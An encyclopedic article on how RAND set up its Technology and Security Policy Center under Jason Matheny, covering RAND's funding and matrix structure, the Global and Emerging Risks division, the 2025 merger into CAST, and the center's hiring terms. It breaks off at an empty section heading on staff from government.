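# How RAND Built Its Technology and Security Policy Center After 2022

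## RAND before 2022 and the choice of Jason Matheny

RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organization based in Santa Monica, California. It studies public policy, mostly for governments, on subjects from air power to schools and health care, and it runs a graduate school. In July 2022 Jason Matheny, an economist who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, became its president. Under him RAND set up a division for Global and Emerging Risks and, inside it, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), which RAND has since merged into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The new center had to fit into an organization with established practices for who pays for research, who picks the questions and who employs the researchers.

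Those habits go back to 1946, when RAND was a research project at the Douglas Aircraft Company with one client, the U.S. Army Air Forces. It was meant to continue in peacetime the kind of work that civilian scientists had done for the military during the Second World War. In 1948, with support from the Ford Foundation, RAND became an independent nonprofit, and in the 1960s it also took up social and economic questions. By August 2023 RAND counted 1,025 people on its research staff, more than half of them with doctorates. *RAND Corporation*, a profile on the nonprofit-research website InfluenceWatch, lists roughly 1,800 employees across the organization. Schneider's 2023 interview, *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, puts the number at nearly 2,000 and yearly revenue at over $350 million.

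### Who pays for the research

Most of that revenue is payment for commissioned work. Federal agencies supplied 87 percent of RAND's U.S. contract and grant revenue in the fiscal year that ended in September 2022, and 88 percent in the next, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. RAND's breakdown for fiscal 2022, as relayed by InfluenceWatch, totals $356.2 million. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and other national security agencies paid $62.1 million, the Air Force $47.4 million and the Army $41.8 million. Together they paid a little over two-fifths of the total, a smaller share than RAND's reputation might suggest. The Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies paid $55.7 million, more than either the Air Force or the Army, and the Department of Homeland Security paid $54.3 million. Private companies paid about 1 percent.

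A commissioned study starts with a question that someone in government wants answered. The sponsor signs a contract that sets out the work, its stages and a date for the final report. Nearly all federal contracts also cover part of RAND's overhead, at rates that RAND negotiates with a Defense Department agency. RAND's researchers can argue with the sponsor about the question, and Matheny told Schneider that maybe a third of the time they persuade it to accept a better one. But the sponsor is paying, so, as Matheny put it, "they own the question. We own the results." The sponsor has no say over the findings, but a question that no sponsor wants to fund goes unstudied unless RAND finds other money.

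That other money is mainly gifts. In RAND's *How We're Funded* their purpose is to pay for questions whose size, complexity or novelty puts them out of reach for RAND's clients. Research that RAND chooses for itself and pays for in this way is self-initiated research. Gifts were a small item in fiscal 2022, at $14.8 million. In fiscal 2023, Matheny's first full year, they came to $74.6 million, while contracts and grants grew only from $382.3 million to $396.3 million. (Some foundation money is on the contracts-and-grants line, so the gifts are not all of RAND's private funding.)

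Total revenue in the same accounts rose by two-fifths in a year, from $356.5 million to $501.7 million. This overstates RAND's growth, because about half of the increase came from investments, which lost value in the first year and gained in the second. Most of the rest came from the rise in gifts.

RAND could not spend all of the gifts as it liked, either, since donors had attached conditions to at least $42.2 million of the 2023 sum. Matheny estimated that year that RAND had less unconstrained money than in its early days as a share of its budget, but as much or maybe more in absolute terms. He credited foundations and some especially ambitious work for clients such as the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that studies long-range security questions.

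### The four federal research centers

RAND does much of its defense and homeland security work through four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), independent bodies that do research for a government department under long-term agreements. According to Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers*, the Defense Department has FFRDCs to meet special long-term needs that neither government staff nor other private organizations can meet as effectively. RAND's *About Arroyo* describes the Army's lasting relationship with outside analysts who maintain deep expertise in its enduring concerns.

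The funding is also steady. Edwards (2016) reported that the Air Force gave RAND a no-bid contract for the Air Force's center, worth up to $231.3 million over as many as five years. That is about $46 million a year, close to what the Air Force paid RAND in fiscal 2022.

RAND (2022) listed the four centers in a January 2022 disclosure to Congress, half a year before Matheny arrived. The clients and subjects below come from RAND's current description.

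| Center | Whom it serves | Some of its subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Project AIR FORCE | The Air Force | Aerospace power, threats and strategy, force operations |
| Arroyo Center | The Army | Doctrine, force design, training, recruiting |
| National Defense Research Institute | The Office of the Secretary of Defense (now also styled "of War"), the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies | Defense strategy, intelligence, weapons acquisition, personnel |
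| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | The Department of Homeland Security | Preparedness and response, acquisition, threat studies |

Projects run through these FFRDCs, but the researchers who work on them formally belong elsewhere. The Arroyo Center sits in RAND's Army Research Division, and the National Security Research Division (NSRD) operates the National Defense Research Institute.

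### Departments, divisions and the market between them

RAND has a matrix structure, in which every researcher has two sets of superiors. Research departments hire and mentor researchers, while research divisions run the projects.

RAND hires researchers through four departments: one for defense and political sciences, one for behavioral and policy sciences, one for engineering and applied sciences, and one that joins economics, sociology and statistics. According to RAND's *Research Department Director (RDD), Defense & Political Sciences (DPS)*, a job notice from 2024, each department receives about 1,000 applications a year, and Defense and Political Sciences hires 35 to 50 people. Candidates go through several interviews with different groups of researchers. Matheny mentions that a standard question is about a time when the candidate helped a struggling colleague. A political scientist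 who has just finished a doctorate, for example, would join at the associate level, the lowest of three. The department then mentors its researchers and takes part in their yearly performance reviews.

The department has no projects of its own. Suppose that NSRD has a commission from the Office of the Secretary of Defense on how allies would behave in a crisis, and the project leader needs someone who knows alliances. Keller hears of it from a colleague, or through her department's matching program for new hires, and the leader takes her on for part of her time. She spends the rest on a homeland security study, working with an engineer from another department. RAND calls this system the internal labor market, because researchers compete for places on teams and project leaders compete for good researchers.

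When the alliance study ends, Keller needs another project. Her department director is responsible for matching researchers with projects, and has a budget for what the notice calls gap coverage, presumably for periods when no project pays for a researcher's time. The director also needs project work, because the post takes up 65 percent of the director's time and research projects take the other 35. Some years later, as a full researcher, Keller leads a study of her own, and the person who supervised her first project may well work for her on it. She can also propose a new project and look for a sponsor, as long as it fits a division's general agenda.

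Matheny likes this arrangement. He described RAND to Schneider as a place where most researchers pick their projects with little direction from above, and where a labor economist who came to study American jobs may end up working on China's aging population. But requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine RAND's topics, according to its FAQ, so Keller chooses among topics that mostly came from other people. Gifts add to the available topics. Under this design, a new division with a new subject cannot simply assign itself a staff. It has to draw people from departments it does not run, and compete for them with divisions that have had the same sponsors for decades. RAND may not follow this design strictly, since Matheny counted at least a dozen business and operating models in use there at once in 2023.

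### Matheny's career and effective altruism

Matheny came from outside RAND, though from a related field. He described his career in a talk on how people can do good through government (Matheny 2017). In college he meant to become an architect, until he came across a stray copy of the World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993. It compared health programs by how much suffering each prevented for its cost, and the differences were so large that he changed his plans. He worked for several years on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mainly in South Asia. In 2002 scientists built a virus from scratch for the first time. Matheny and many of his colleagues feared that somebody would use the same method to bring back smallpox or the 1918 influenza, so he moved from working on natural diseases to working on engineered ones.

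That led him to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He said he did not think he was especially good at this research and asked how he could get more money to people who were better at it. So he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the U.S. intelligence agencies. He started there as a program manager and became director in 2015, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *Jason Matheny*.

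IARPA gives a program manager a budget and wide freedom, sets research teams to compete against a common measure, and stops funding the teams that fail. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), an interview about his time at IARPA, Matheny discussed the forecasting tournaments that the agency ran to see which methods predicted world events most accurately. He also described questions that IARPA added to its standard list for new programs. Staff had to ask how long a rival state or terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it.

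Matheny left IARPA in 2018 and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University on national security and new technology. Schneider remarked to him that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave CSET a lot of latitude in its early years. CSET took RAND as its model. Matheny told Statecraft that it hired people from RAND and that its reports looked like RAND's, down to the font. He next went to the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security in roles at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council.

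Matheny gave the 2017 talk to an effective altruism audience. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford describes effective altruism as a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, whether through donations, careers or volunteering. Some of its members work on global poverty and health, some on animal welfare, and some prioritize catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Matheny had also spoken at EA Global, the movement's conference, in 2016, while he was running IARPA.

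In a 2017 talk, Matheny spoke as a member of the effective altruism movement and said there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions that we should be picking as effective altruists." He argued that even fairly junior officials influence very large budgets, and that an official with a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision has an expected effect of $1 billion. This argument depends on the 10 percent figure, for which he offered no evidence beyond his own experience, and it measures how much money is affected rather than how much good is done. He also mentioned think tanks as a way to influence government from outside, and named five, not including RAND. He closed by asking people who wanted jobs in national security or in reducing global catastrophic risks to contact him.

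The AI risk community consists of the researchers, funders and organizations whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, but some effective altruists work on other causes, such as malaria, and some people who fear advanced AI have no tie to the movement. The community focuses much of its attention on the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2023, Matheny told Statecraft that most of the major labs were sincerely trying to find out how people could misuse their tools.

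### The appointment

On June 7, 2022, RAND (2022) announced that Matheny would become its sixth president and chief executive on July 5, succeeding Michael D. Rich, who had led RAND since 2011. The search committee had considered nearly 200 people. It had asked staff, clients, grantmakers and donors what leadership RAND needed, then weighed the candidates' past performance and their plans for the organization.

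Michael Leiter, who chaired the board of trustees, said Matheny's "vision, intellectual leadership, research experience, and innovative mindset" had set him apart. The board also liked his belief that RAND could help with the most important policy problems and his ideas for supporting the next generation of policy researchers. Leiter did not mention AI or catastrophic risk. The announcement is weak evidence of what the trustees said in private, and Matheny's interests were publicly known, since Congress had put him on its National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Still, the board did not ask him in the announcement to build a center on AI, which RAND already studied for its defense clients.

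A year after Matheny took the job, Schneider asked him how he might have surprised the board and the staff. Matheny said that "folks pretty much knew what they were getting," which was someone with a little knowledge of a few policy areas who would try to cut down on process and get research out faster. He was wary of reorganizing because a structural change affects 2,000 people's lives and is hard to undo. But he wanted RAND to do more on subjects that cut across its divisions, such as technology and China, and to run many small experiments in how it organized its work. He was still president on October 6, 2026, when RAND (2026) quoted him in its announcement of a new chair in Taiwan policy.

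## The new division and its centers

Matheny added a division, Global and Emerging Risks (GER), for subjects that cut across RAND's research divisions. RAND's *Leadership* lists it alongside six others, which cover the Air Force, the Army, other defense clients, homeland security, health, and education, employment and infrastructure. Each division has its own vice president. Matheny was wary of reorganizing, and adding a division was a milder step than restructuring the existing ones.

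*Associate Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division (GER)*, a RAND job notice from autumn 2024, gives the fullest account of the division's purpose. GER was to study "the most consequential challenges to civilization and global security." RAND's reason for treating these separately was that no one country, let alone one government department, can be responsible for such risks. This matters because RAND depends on commissioned research, and a risk that no office is responsible for will probably find no sponsor. RAND then needs another source of money and a unit to spend it.

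RAND also wanted GER to be a place where experts from across the organization could work on these risks together. According to the notice, the associate director was to help the other U.S. divisions find business and coordinate with them on how RAND approached the government. This was presumably also meant to avoid conflict, since GER would compete with those divisions for researchers.

### When the division and its centers opened

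RAND's descriptions of GER give no founding date. On its page about CAST, RAND calls TASP and the Meselson Center the division's "inaugural centers," which suggests that they opened with GER or soon after, but the page does not give their opening dates either. Other documents narrow down these dates.

In mid-2023, a year into the job, Matheny told Schneider that he thought China, technology, climate and energy, the resilience of democracies, and inequality cut across RAND's divisions. He also mentioned that RAND had just advertised a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, so TASP's name was in use by then. Jeff Alstott was TASP's founding director, but when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023, he introduced himself as a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*), so it is unclear whether he was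 already running a center.

GER had begun work by January 2024. *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported on an exercise in which teams of experts played malicious groups, and a library record credits GER alongside the three researchers. A RAND newsletter of January 25, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), presented the study as new. RAND therefore created the division within about eighteen months after Matheny arrived in July 2022. The best guess for TASP is mid-2023, based on the fellowship, though RAND may have advertised the fellowship before it created the center.

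By the autumn of 2024, GER contained a large and varied group of centers and other units. The job notice lists four centers devoted to particular subjects: TASP, the Meselson Center, the China Research Center, and the Center for Climate and Energy Futures. These centers covered three of the five subjects that Matheny had named to Schneider, with two centers for technology and none for democracy or inequality. GER also oversaw seven units for research methods, such as gaming, causal inference and forecasting, along with RAND's international chairs, who are senior scholars of particular countries and regions.

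### TASP and the Meselson Center

The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) profile *Jeff Alstott* (2025) describes TASP's work as "policy R&D on technology competition and risks." It dates from April 2025, when Alstott was still the center's director. In its listing for a panel on biosafety and pandemic preparedness that month, Brookings Institution (2025) named Sella Nevo, who had come to RAND from Google, as director of the Meselson Center.

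When RAND later merged the two centers, it said TASP had studied how dual-use technologies (those with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as AI and biotechnology) change global competition and the threats countries face. It said the Meselson Center had worked on reducing risks from biological threats and emerging technologies.

On these descriptions, both centers could work on AI and on biology. They seem to have differed in approach. TASP started from a technology's effect on the balance between states, while the Meselson Center started from a particular danger and how to reduce it. Although the Meselson Center's main subject was biology, it produced RAND's best-known work on AI security, a report on how to protect model weights. Weights are the numbers that encode everything an AI model has learned, so a thief who copies them has the model. Nevo discussed his team's report in the 80,000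 Hours podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, presented a toolkit from the Meselson Center for institutions deciding whether to disclose a biological finding that someone could misuse. The catalog record for a paper on AI standards by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues lists the paper under TASP, which fits that center's work on rules and policy for technology.

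### What a center can do inside a division

A center in GER is organized around a subject instead of a client. A research department has staff but no projects, while an FFRDC program has steady funding but must spend it on the concerns of its government client.

One example is the theft of model weights. The weights belong to private companies, the most capable thieves are foreign intelligence services, and a stolen model could harm anybody. The Arroyo Center could justify a study of how the Army should protect its own AI systems, and the homeland security center could perhaps study the danger to American infrastructure, but each would cover only part of the problem. A center funded by gifts can study the whole problem without waiting for an agency to ask, and it can share its findings with anyone who needs them. CAST has since done this with a related problem. In RAND's *Safeguarding the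 Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo explained that CAST had given both the U.S. government and the frontier labs recommendations for data centers secure enough to withstand the most capable states, which can spend billions of dollars and combine digital attacks, physical attacks and insiders.

A center can also keep working on a subject after a project team breaks up, because its director carries an agenda from one study to the next and can build a standing team around it. In a job notice for a senior research lead at CAST, RAND described an AI security portfolio with two major teams and more than 15 researchers. The portfolio's lead reports to Nevo. These teams are much more permanent than the project teams in RAND's internal labor market.

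CAST still takes researchers from throughout RAND and students from its graduate school, and they can usually work there full-time or part-time. Keller, the political scientist from the alliance study, could work two days a week at a center and spend the rest on a defense project, if her skills were useful there. But CAST also has operations leads for talent and for people, so it seems to have taken on some of the work that RAND's matrix mostly leaves to the departments, while remaining part of a division.

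The managers also do research. The associate director spends half their time on management and half on research projects. The post lasts five years and may be extended by one or two. RAND treats such management posts as temporary assignments for experienced researchers, who keep their regular employment when the term ends.

A center lacks the security of an FFRDC. The Air Force can renew an agreement for years at a time, whereas a center that depends on gifts has to keep its donors interested. According to the job notice, the associate director helps set revenue and hiring targets, holds events for possible donors and looks after GER's advisory board, which RAND describes as a philanthropic board that advises on research areas. Donors on that board support the division and have at least an advisory say in what it studies next.

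### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET, was an important early donor. It supported RAND in April 2023, and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He used it for a technology policy training program, the graduate school, a new research center for China studies, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security priorities. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. Open Philanthropy classifies it as work on potential risks from advanced AI, although the China center and the graduate school cover much else. The gift came just after the end of RAND's 2023 fiscal year, so it was presumably in addition to the gifts RAND reported for that year. Open Philanthropy's other discretionary gifts include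 $6 million under TASP's name, and $5 million and $2.5 million in 2024 for emerging technology, fellowships and research. With the October gift, these total $24 million. The terms matter as much as the sum because they let RAND's president, rather than the donor, choose what the money was for, though Open Philanthropy could still decide whether to give again. The donor base has since widened. By July 2026 RAND was thanking 19 supporters of GER, among them Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Pew Charitable Trusts and GER's own advisory board.

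### An earlier center and Matheny's experiments

RAND had tried something similar before. *Andrew Parasiliti Named Director of Center for Global Risk and Security* (2014) describes a center that brought several disciplines together to study emerging security threats, a description that nearly fits GER too. Parasiliti, a Middle East specialist who had edited the news site Al-Monitor, became the center's director in August 2014. He replaced Gregory Treverton, a long-time RAND analyst who had left to chair the National Intelligence Council.

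LittleSis, a database that its users edit, places the older center under RAND's International Programs. That single center covered the whole field of emerging threats. GER is a division, so its head ranks with the heads of Project AIR FORCE and NSRD, and each of its centers has a narrower subject and its own director. The leaders' backgrounds also differ. Parasiliti had made his career in foreign policy, while the founding directors of TASP and the Meselson Center were both information scientists. The older center was not among the units in GER's 2024 notice, but that is not enough to call it a failure, because a center can end for many reasons, including the departure of the person who kept it running.

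GER also fits what Matheny told Schneider he wanted. He hoped RAND would have enough variety in its operating models to match each group's design to its project's goals, and he thought that highly innovative groups often sit inside larger organizations. His example was CSET, which was small but could draw on Georgetown University's infrastructure. TASP had a similar position in RAND, where it could set its own agenda and still use RAND's researchers, graduate school and standing with the defense agencies.

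The division contained several such arrangements. TASP and the Meselson Center each had a subject and a research program. The methods units had no policy subject and offered techniques that researchers in any division might need. A chair was built around one scholar and one region. If one arrangement worked badly, RAND could change it without disturbing its work for the Army or the Air Force. It did so in 2025, when it closed two centers and opened a new one.

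### The merger into CAST

TASP and the Meselson Center merged on October 1, 2025, to form the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND announced the merger in a newsletter after it took effect, explaining that the new center would "unite world-class policy analysis with leading technical expertise" and so help decisionmakers deal with global emerging threats.

This reason is too general to explain much, since it could apply to almost any merger of two research centers. If it means that TASP had the policy analysts and the Meselson Center had the technical experts, it fits poorly, because information scientists led both. The overlap between the centers is a more specific explanation, though RAND did not offer it. The two centers were in the same division and worked on AI and biotechnology, and they probably approached some of the same officials, companies and donors. A government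 official who wanted RAND's view on how AI might help someone make a biological weapon could reasonably have gone to either.

The announcement did not name a leader for CAST or mention what would happen to the two directors. Nevo, the director of the Meselson Center, became CAST's founding director. His earlier work on model weights was relevant to the combined center's focus on AI. RAND's *Staff* lists eight people as the center's leadership in late 2026. Alstott is not among them, and it is unclear whether he chose to step back, took another role at RAND or left.

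Four people under Nevo head areas of research:

- Bill Zito, the associate director, heads AI policy.
- Henry Willis heads biorisk and resilience. He was one of the researchers who worked with Atanda on the Meselson Center's disclosure toolkit.
- Erich Devendorf heads AI security.
- Steph Guerra heads AIxBio, RAND's label for the area where AI and biotechnology meet.

Mark McEuen heads operations, and Hiba Iqteit and Alana Morro lead parts of it. Three of the center's eight leaders work on operations, which suggests that the center is fairly large.

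RAND lists eight research areas for CAST but does not say which parent center each came from. Their origins have to be inferred from the earlier work and the purposes of the two centers, and for several areas the only evidence is the subject matter.

| Research area | What CAST does in it | Likely parent |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Studies how to secure frontier AI systems and what AI can do in cyberattack and defense | Meselson Center, whose director led the work on model weights |
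| Bioresilience | Develops and tests ways to detect new pathogens, contain outbreaks and protect essential services | Meselson Center, which had biological threats as its main subject |
| Mirror biology | Helps policymakers avoid paths to "mirror life," possible organisms made of mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants | Meselson Center, by subject |
| AIxBio | Studies how people could misuse AI in biotechnology and how to prevent it | Both |
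| Technology policy and governance | Drafts and criticizes specific legal and policy options | TASP, which published on AI standards |
| Compute | Estimates how much computing power frontier AI needs and how governments can use it as a policy tool | TASP, by subject |
| AI and energy | Studies how much electricity AI needs and what follows from that | TASP, by subject |
| AI analysts | Builds AI systems to do CAST's own research faster and on a larger scale | Unclear, possibly new |

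The newsletter that announced the merger also presented recent work from the two centers, which gives an idea of the range Nevo took over. One report identified 66 barriers to expanding the American power grid's capacity, including slow permits and costly connections, and estimated that its proposals could free between 92 and 297 gigawatts by 2030. Another examined how the United States could protect its essential workers from a catastrophic pandemic before any vaccine existed. It recommended stockpiles of respirators and air-cleaning systems for pathogens that spread fast or that spread widely before anyone has symptoms, and more research on safe structures for pathogens that persist and multiply in the environment.

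A third project drew on the fields of both merged groups, since it needed people who understood biological misuse and people who understood AI. With the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, RAND researchers reviewed more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology and studied 57 of the most advanced closely. They marked 13 as a high priority for reducing risk. Many of the riskiest tools were fully open source, so anyone could use them. The project is the best argument for the merger in the newsletter and a better one than RAND made.

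RAND's work on AI security continued under the new name. In a CAST report, RAND moved from studying the theft of weights to studying the theft of algorithmic insights, the ideas behind an AI system. These are harder to protect because people carry them in their heads, so the report examined compartmentalization, where each employee learns only what the job requires, and its drawbacks for an organization. CAST also runs Canary, a joint initiative with the AI evaluation organization METR. Nevo said the evaluation work began around 2023, near the time of TASP's fellowship notice.

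Nevo, CAST's director, said its most important role was to sit between technologists, national security officials and policymakers. He thought the center was "pretty uniquely placed" because it understood the technical side and had credibility with the national security community. He also called it pivotal to U.S. policy in recent years, though he was judging his own center, and for most of those years only its predecessors existed.

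### CAST's neighbors in the division

CAST is one of several GER units that work on AI or on competition between states. RAND's pages give exact dates for some of these units and show only when others first appeared.

| Unit | Date | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Risk and Security | In existence by August 2014 | Gregory Treverton, then Andrew Parasiliti from August 2014 |
| Global and Emerging Risks | At work by January 2024 | Jim Mitre until January 2026, Matan Chorev from March 12, 2026 |
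| TASP | Listed by autumn 2024, merged October 1, 2025 | Jeff Alstott, founding director |
| Meselson Center | Listed by autumn 2024, merged October 1, 2025 | Sella Nevo (in post in April 2025) |
| CAST | October 1, 2025 | Sella Nevo, founding director |
| China Research Center | Planned by October 2023, listed by autumn 2024 | Jude Blanchette (in post in July 2026) |
| Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | Listed by March 2026 | Joel Predd (in post in July 2026) |
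| Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy | Listed under GER by July 2026 | Miranda Priebe (in post in July 2026) |
| Forecasting Initiative | Listed by autumn 2024 | Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo (in post in July 2026) |
| Pardee Center for Longer Range Global Policy and the Future Human Condition | Listed under GER by autumn 2024 | Nidhi Kalra (in post in July 2026) |

The division got a new director soon after the merger. RAND (2026) announced that Mitre, who had led GER, would become its chief research officer on January 12, 2026. He would oversee all its U.S.-based research and set priorities for its research divisions, which GER had joined only a few years before. RAND advertised the vacancy in *Vice President and Director, Global and Emerging Risks Research Division*. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) reports that it filled the post internally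 on March 12.

Chorev, a former State Department official, had joined in March 2025 as GER's deputy director. His RAND profile, *Matan Chorev*, instead lists him as associate director. That was the title in the job notice from the previous autumn, so he probably came to RAND through that search.

The March announcement also shows a shift in the division's emphasis. It names CAST, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI and the China Research Center, followed by the chairs, the Forecasting Initiative and the work on decisions under deep uncertainty. The Center for Climate and Energy Futures was in the 2024 notice, but it is missing from the March announcement and from GER's July 2026 list of center directors. Most of the methods centers are also missing from both. RAND may have closed these units, moved them to other divisions or left them out, and GER still lists a changing climate among its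 concerns. But two of the centers in the March announcement have AI in their names, and the only center added since then is about American grand strategy.

The China Research Center covers subjects that RAND's defense work on China tends to leave out. According to RAND's *International Chairs*, it builds expertise on China's internal politics and decisionmaking, its social, economic and environmental problems, and nonmilitary competition, such as diplomacy and investment in science. Blanchette leads the center as the Tang Chair in China Research. GER has other chairs for China policy, Russia and Eurasia, Korea, Israel, and strategy and diplomacy. The same page lists a Taiwan Policy Initiative as vacant.

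The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is the center closest to CAST. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The center does not appear in the autumn 2024 notice, so RAND probably opened it between then and March 2026. GER had worked on the subject before the center opened. While he ran the division, Mitre and three colleagues wrote an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on six ways AI might lead to war. For example, a state might attack because AI had made it stronger, or because it feared that AI would soon strengthen a rival. They concluded that AI was unlikely to set off a major war directly, since nuclear deterrence and leaders' habit of managing crises would still hold most states back.

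This is close to TASP's old subject of how technology changes global competition. With a separate center for geopolitics, CAST can focus more on technical questions: how to secure a data center, how much computing power a model needs, and what an AI system can do in a biology laboratory. The boundary is not strict. Salman Ahmed, the chair in strategy and diplomacy, also studies what AGI would mean for U.S. national security. In the autumn of 2026, GER's front page, titled *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, carried a paper on U.S. strategy for superintelligence, a wargame about AI in a conflict with China, and an interview with Guerra on biosecurity. Because so many units share a subject, GER could end up with the kind of overlap that TASP and the Meselson Center had before the merger.

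## How the center recruited its staff

Alstott told Schneider in 2025 that TASP had between 50 and 100 people, "depending on how you count." The count presumably varied because people worked there on different terms. Regular RAND researchers can stay for a whole career, while residents and visiting associates hold posts of one to three years. Adjuncts typically work mainly elsewhere and join particular RAND projects. TASP also had fellows, and an outside organization paid the salaries of some of them.

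The fixed-term posts helped the center get around a limit of RAND's matrix structure. They let a center advertise directly for someone who understood AI chips or knew how to attack a data center, instead of borrowing people whom the departments had hired for other subjects. RAND also didn't promise work beyond the term, which suited a center that depended on gifts.

### Terms, pay and clearances

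In a job notice from about 2025, RAND sought technical AI policy research scientists for TASP. In another, it sought AI security residents for the newly merged CAST. A third notice, RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), appeared in April 2026.

| | Research scientist, TASP | AI security resident, CAST | AI policy resident, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | One year, renewable up to three in total | Two years, renewable | Three years, renewable |
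| Pay, associate | $115,400–$167,300 | $118,500–$171,900 | $110,900–$152,500 |
| Pay, specialist | $137,000–$209,000 | $146,200–$211,900 | $126,400–$183,300 |
| Pay, expert | $157,800–$246,600 | $167,300–$261,400 | No posts at this level |

At the associate level, all three posts required a doctorate in a relevant field, a master's degree with three years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. Keller's new doctorate in political science met this requirement for all three. But the security post also required programming skills and experience managing technical teams, so she would realistically have applied for the policy post. A security specialist could earn up to $28,600 a year more than a policy specialist.

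RAND said TASP's one-year term was meant "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change." In 2023, Matheny had told Schneider that many of RAND's AI and biosecurity researchers felt an urgency that had been more common in the 1950s. Some RAND staff in those years turned down pensions because they expected to die in a nuclear war before they could collect them.

A one-year first term is short for serious research, though. Alstott's example of the center's good work, a ranking of ways to get more electricity for AI data centers, took about a year to produce. The later notices offered terms of two and three years. RAND may have concluded that one year was too short, but the notices are for different jobs and are too few to establish a trend.

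The center hired in Washington, San Francisco, Boston, Santa Monica and Pittsburgh, and would consider fully remote applicants. It also accepted part-time researchers who could work at least 20 hours a week.

None of the posts required a security clearance. The job site that carried the first two notices labeled each one "Secret", but in the notices themselves RAND stated only a preference for people who could get a clearance. This opened the posts to foreigners, and RAND would consider visa support for the security residents. But staff without clearances could not do classified work, which Alstott regarded as one of RAND's central advantages over other think tanks. He said that on some questions secret intelligence changes the conclusion. A foreign specialist in AI chips could contribute to a public report but would probably never learn whether the classified evidence contradicted it.

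### What the center looked for

TASP wanted applicants to show an interest in AI governance or AI infrastructure, and it accepted personal blog posts as evidence. That helped people who had learned the subject outside a university, as many in the AI risk community had. Applicants also had to send a writing sample, but those who had nothing from their jobs they could share, such as model developers, could instead summarize their work in less than a page.

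Applicants also had to understand "the importance of powerful AI systems" for national security, and people who thought that importance exaggerated might have hesitated to apply. CAST's 2026 notice had a more neutral requirement for policy residents, who were asked to understand AI's capabilities, limits and security risks. It also listed ethics, law or philosophy as a useful background. For security residents, RAND preferred people who had trained in computer network operations or worked on red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses.

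Matheny told Schneider that RAND looked for people who were kind as well as brilliant and hardworking. Besides a question about helping a struggling colleague, some interview panels asked applicants how they thought about compassion toward future generations whom a policy decision would affect, particularly when the job concerned long-term issues. Matheny was describing RAND as a whole, but TASP's jobs fit the description of long-term work well.

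His reasoning was partly practical, since RAND's researchers work in teams and a manager who keeps a brilliant but unpleasant person will lose the other talented people on the team. He also thought the world would need a lot of compassion toward future generations, and he claimed that people who are compassionate toward those around them tend to have it. He offered no evidence for this correlation. Applicants can prepare a good story about a colleague, and he admitted that RAND had no "magic solution" for finding kind people.

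The question about future generations probably favored people from effective altruism and the AI risk community, since many of them had spent years discussing it. But someone who had worked on climate policy or public debt would also have had plenty to say.

### Staff from technology companies

Sella Nevo is the clearest case of a senior recruit from the technology industry. At Google he led a team that applied machine learning to humanitarian and development problems, including flood forecasting. He is also an expert in information security. The Meselson Center's study of model weights required both skills, because the researchers had to know how companies train and run AI models and how an intelligence service might steal one. According to RAND, that work set a security standard that many frontier labs now use.

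Nevo told RAND in July 2026 that his main motive was "pretty far from bio or cyber or even AI." When he was 13, he joined a program to visit lonely Holocaust survivors. After the first afternoon, he realized that he had done something that mattered that day, and that he had never been able to say that before. He has since looked for work that would give him more such days, which eventually led him to technology policy.

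Few people, if any, are known to have joined TASP or CAST from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The centers wanted such people. TASP's notice listed work at frontier AI companies among the preferred experience, and CAST's security notice listed experience in training AI models. A few of the more than 50 staff may well have had such experience, but no senior figure is known to have come from a frontier lab, probably in part because of RAND's salaries. Some lab employees did take policy jobs in Washington. A Politico article from autumn 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, mentions a fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office who had come directly from OpenAI.

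Staff hired from the technology industry brought experience in building and protecting machine-learning systems, but apparently little recent inside knowledge of how a frontier lab makes decisions. For that, the center had to rely on its contacts with the labs, which decide what to tell outsiders. Working at Google also doesn't teach people how a budget moves through the Pentagon or which White House official will decide a question.

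### Staff from government

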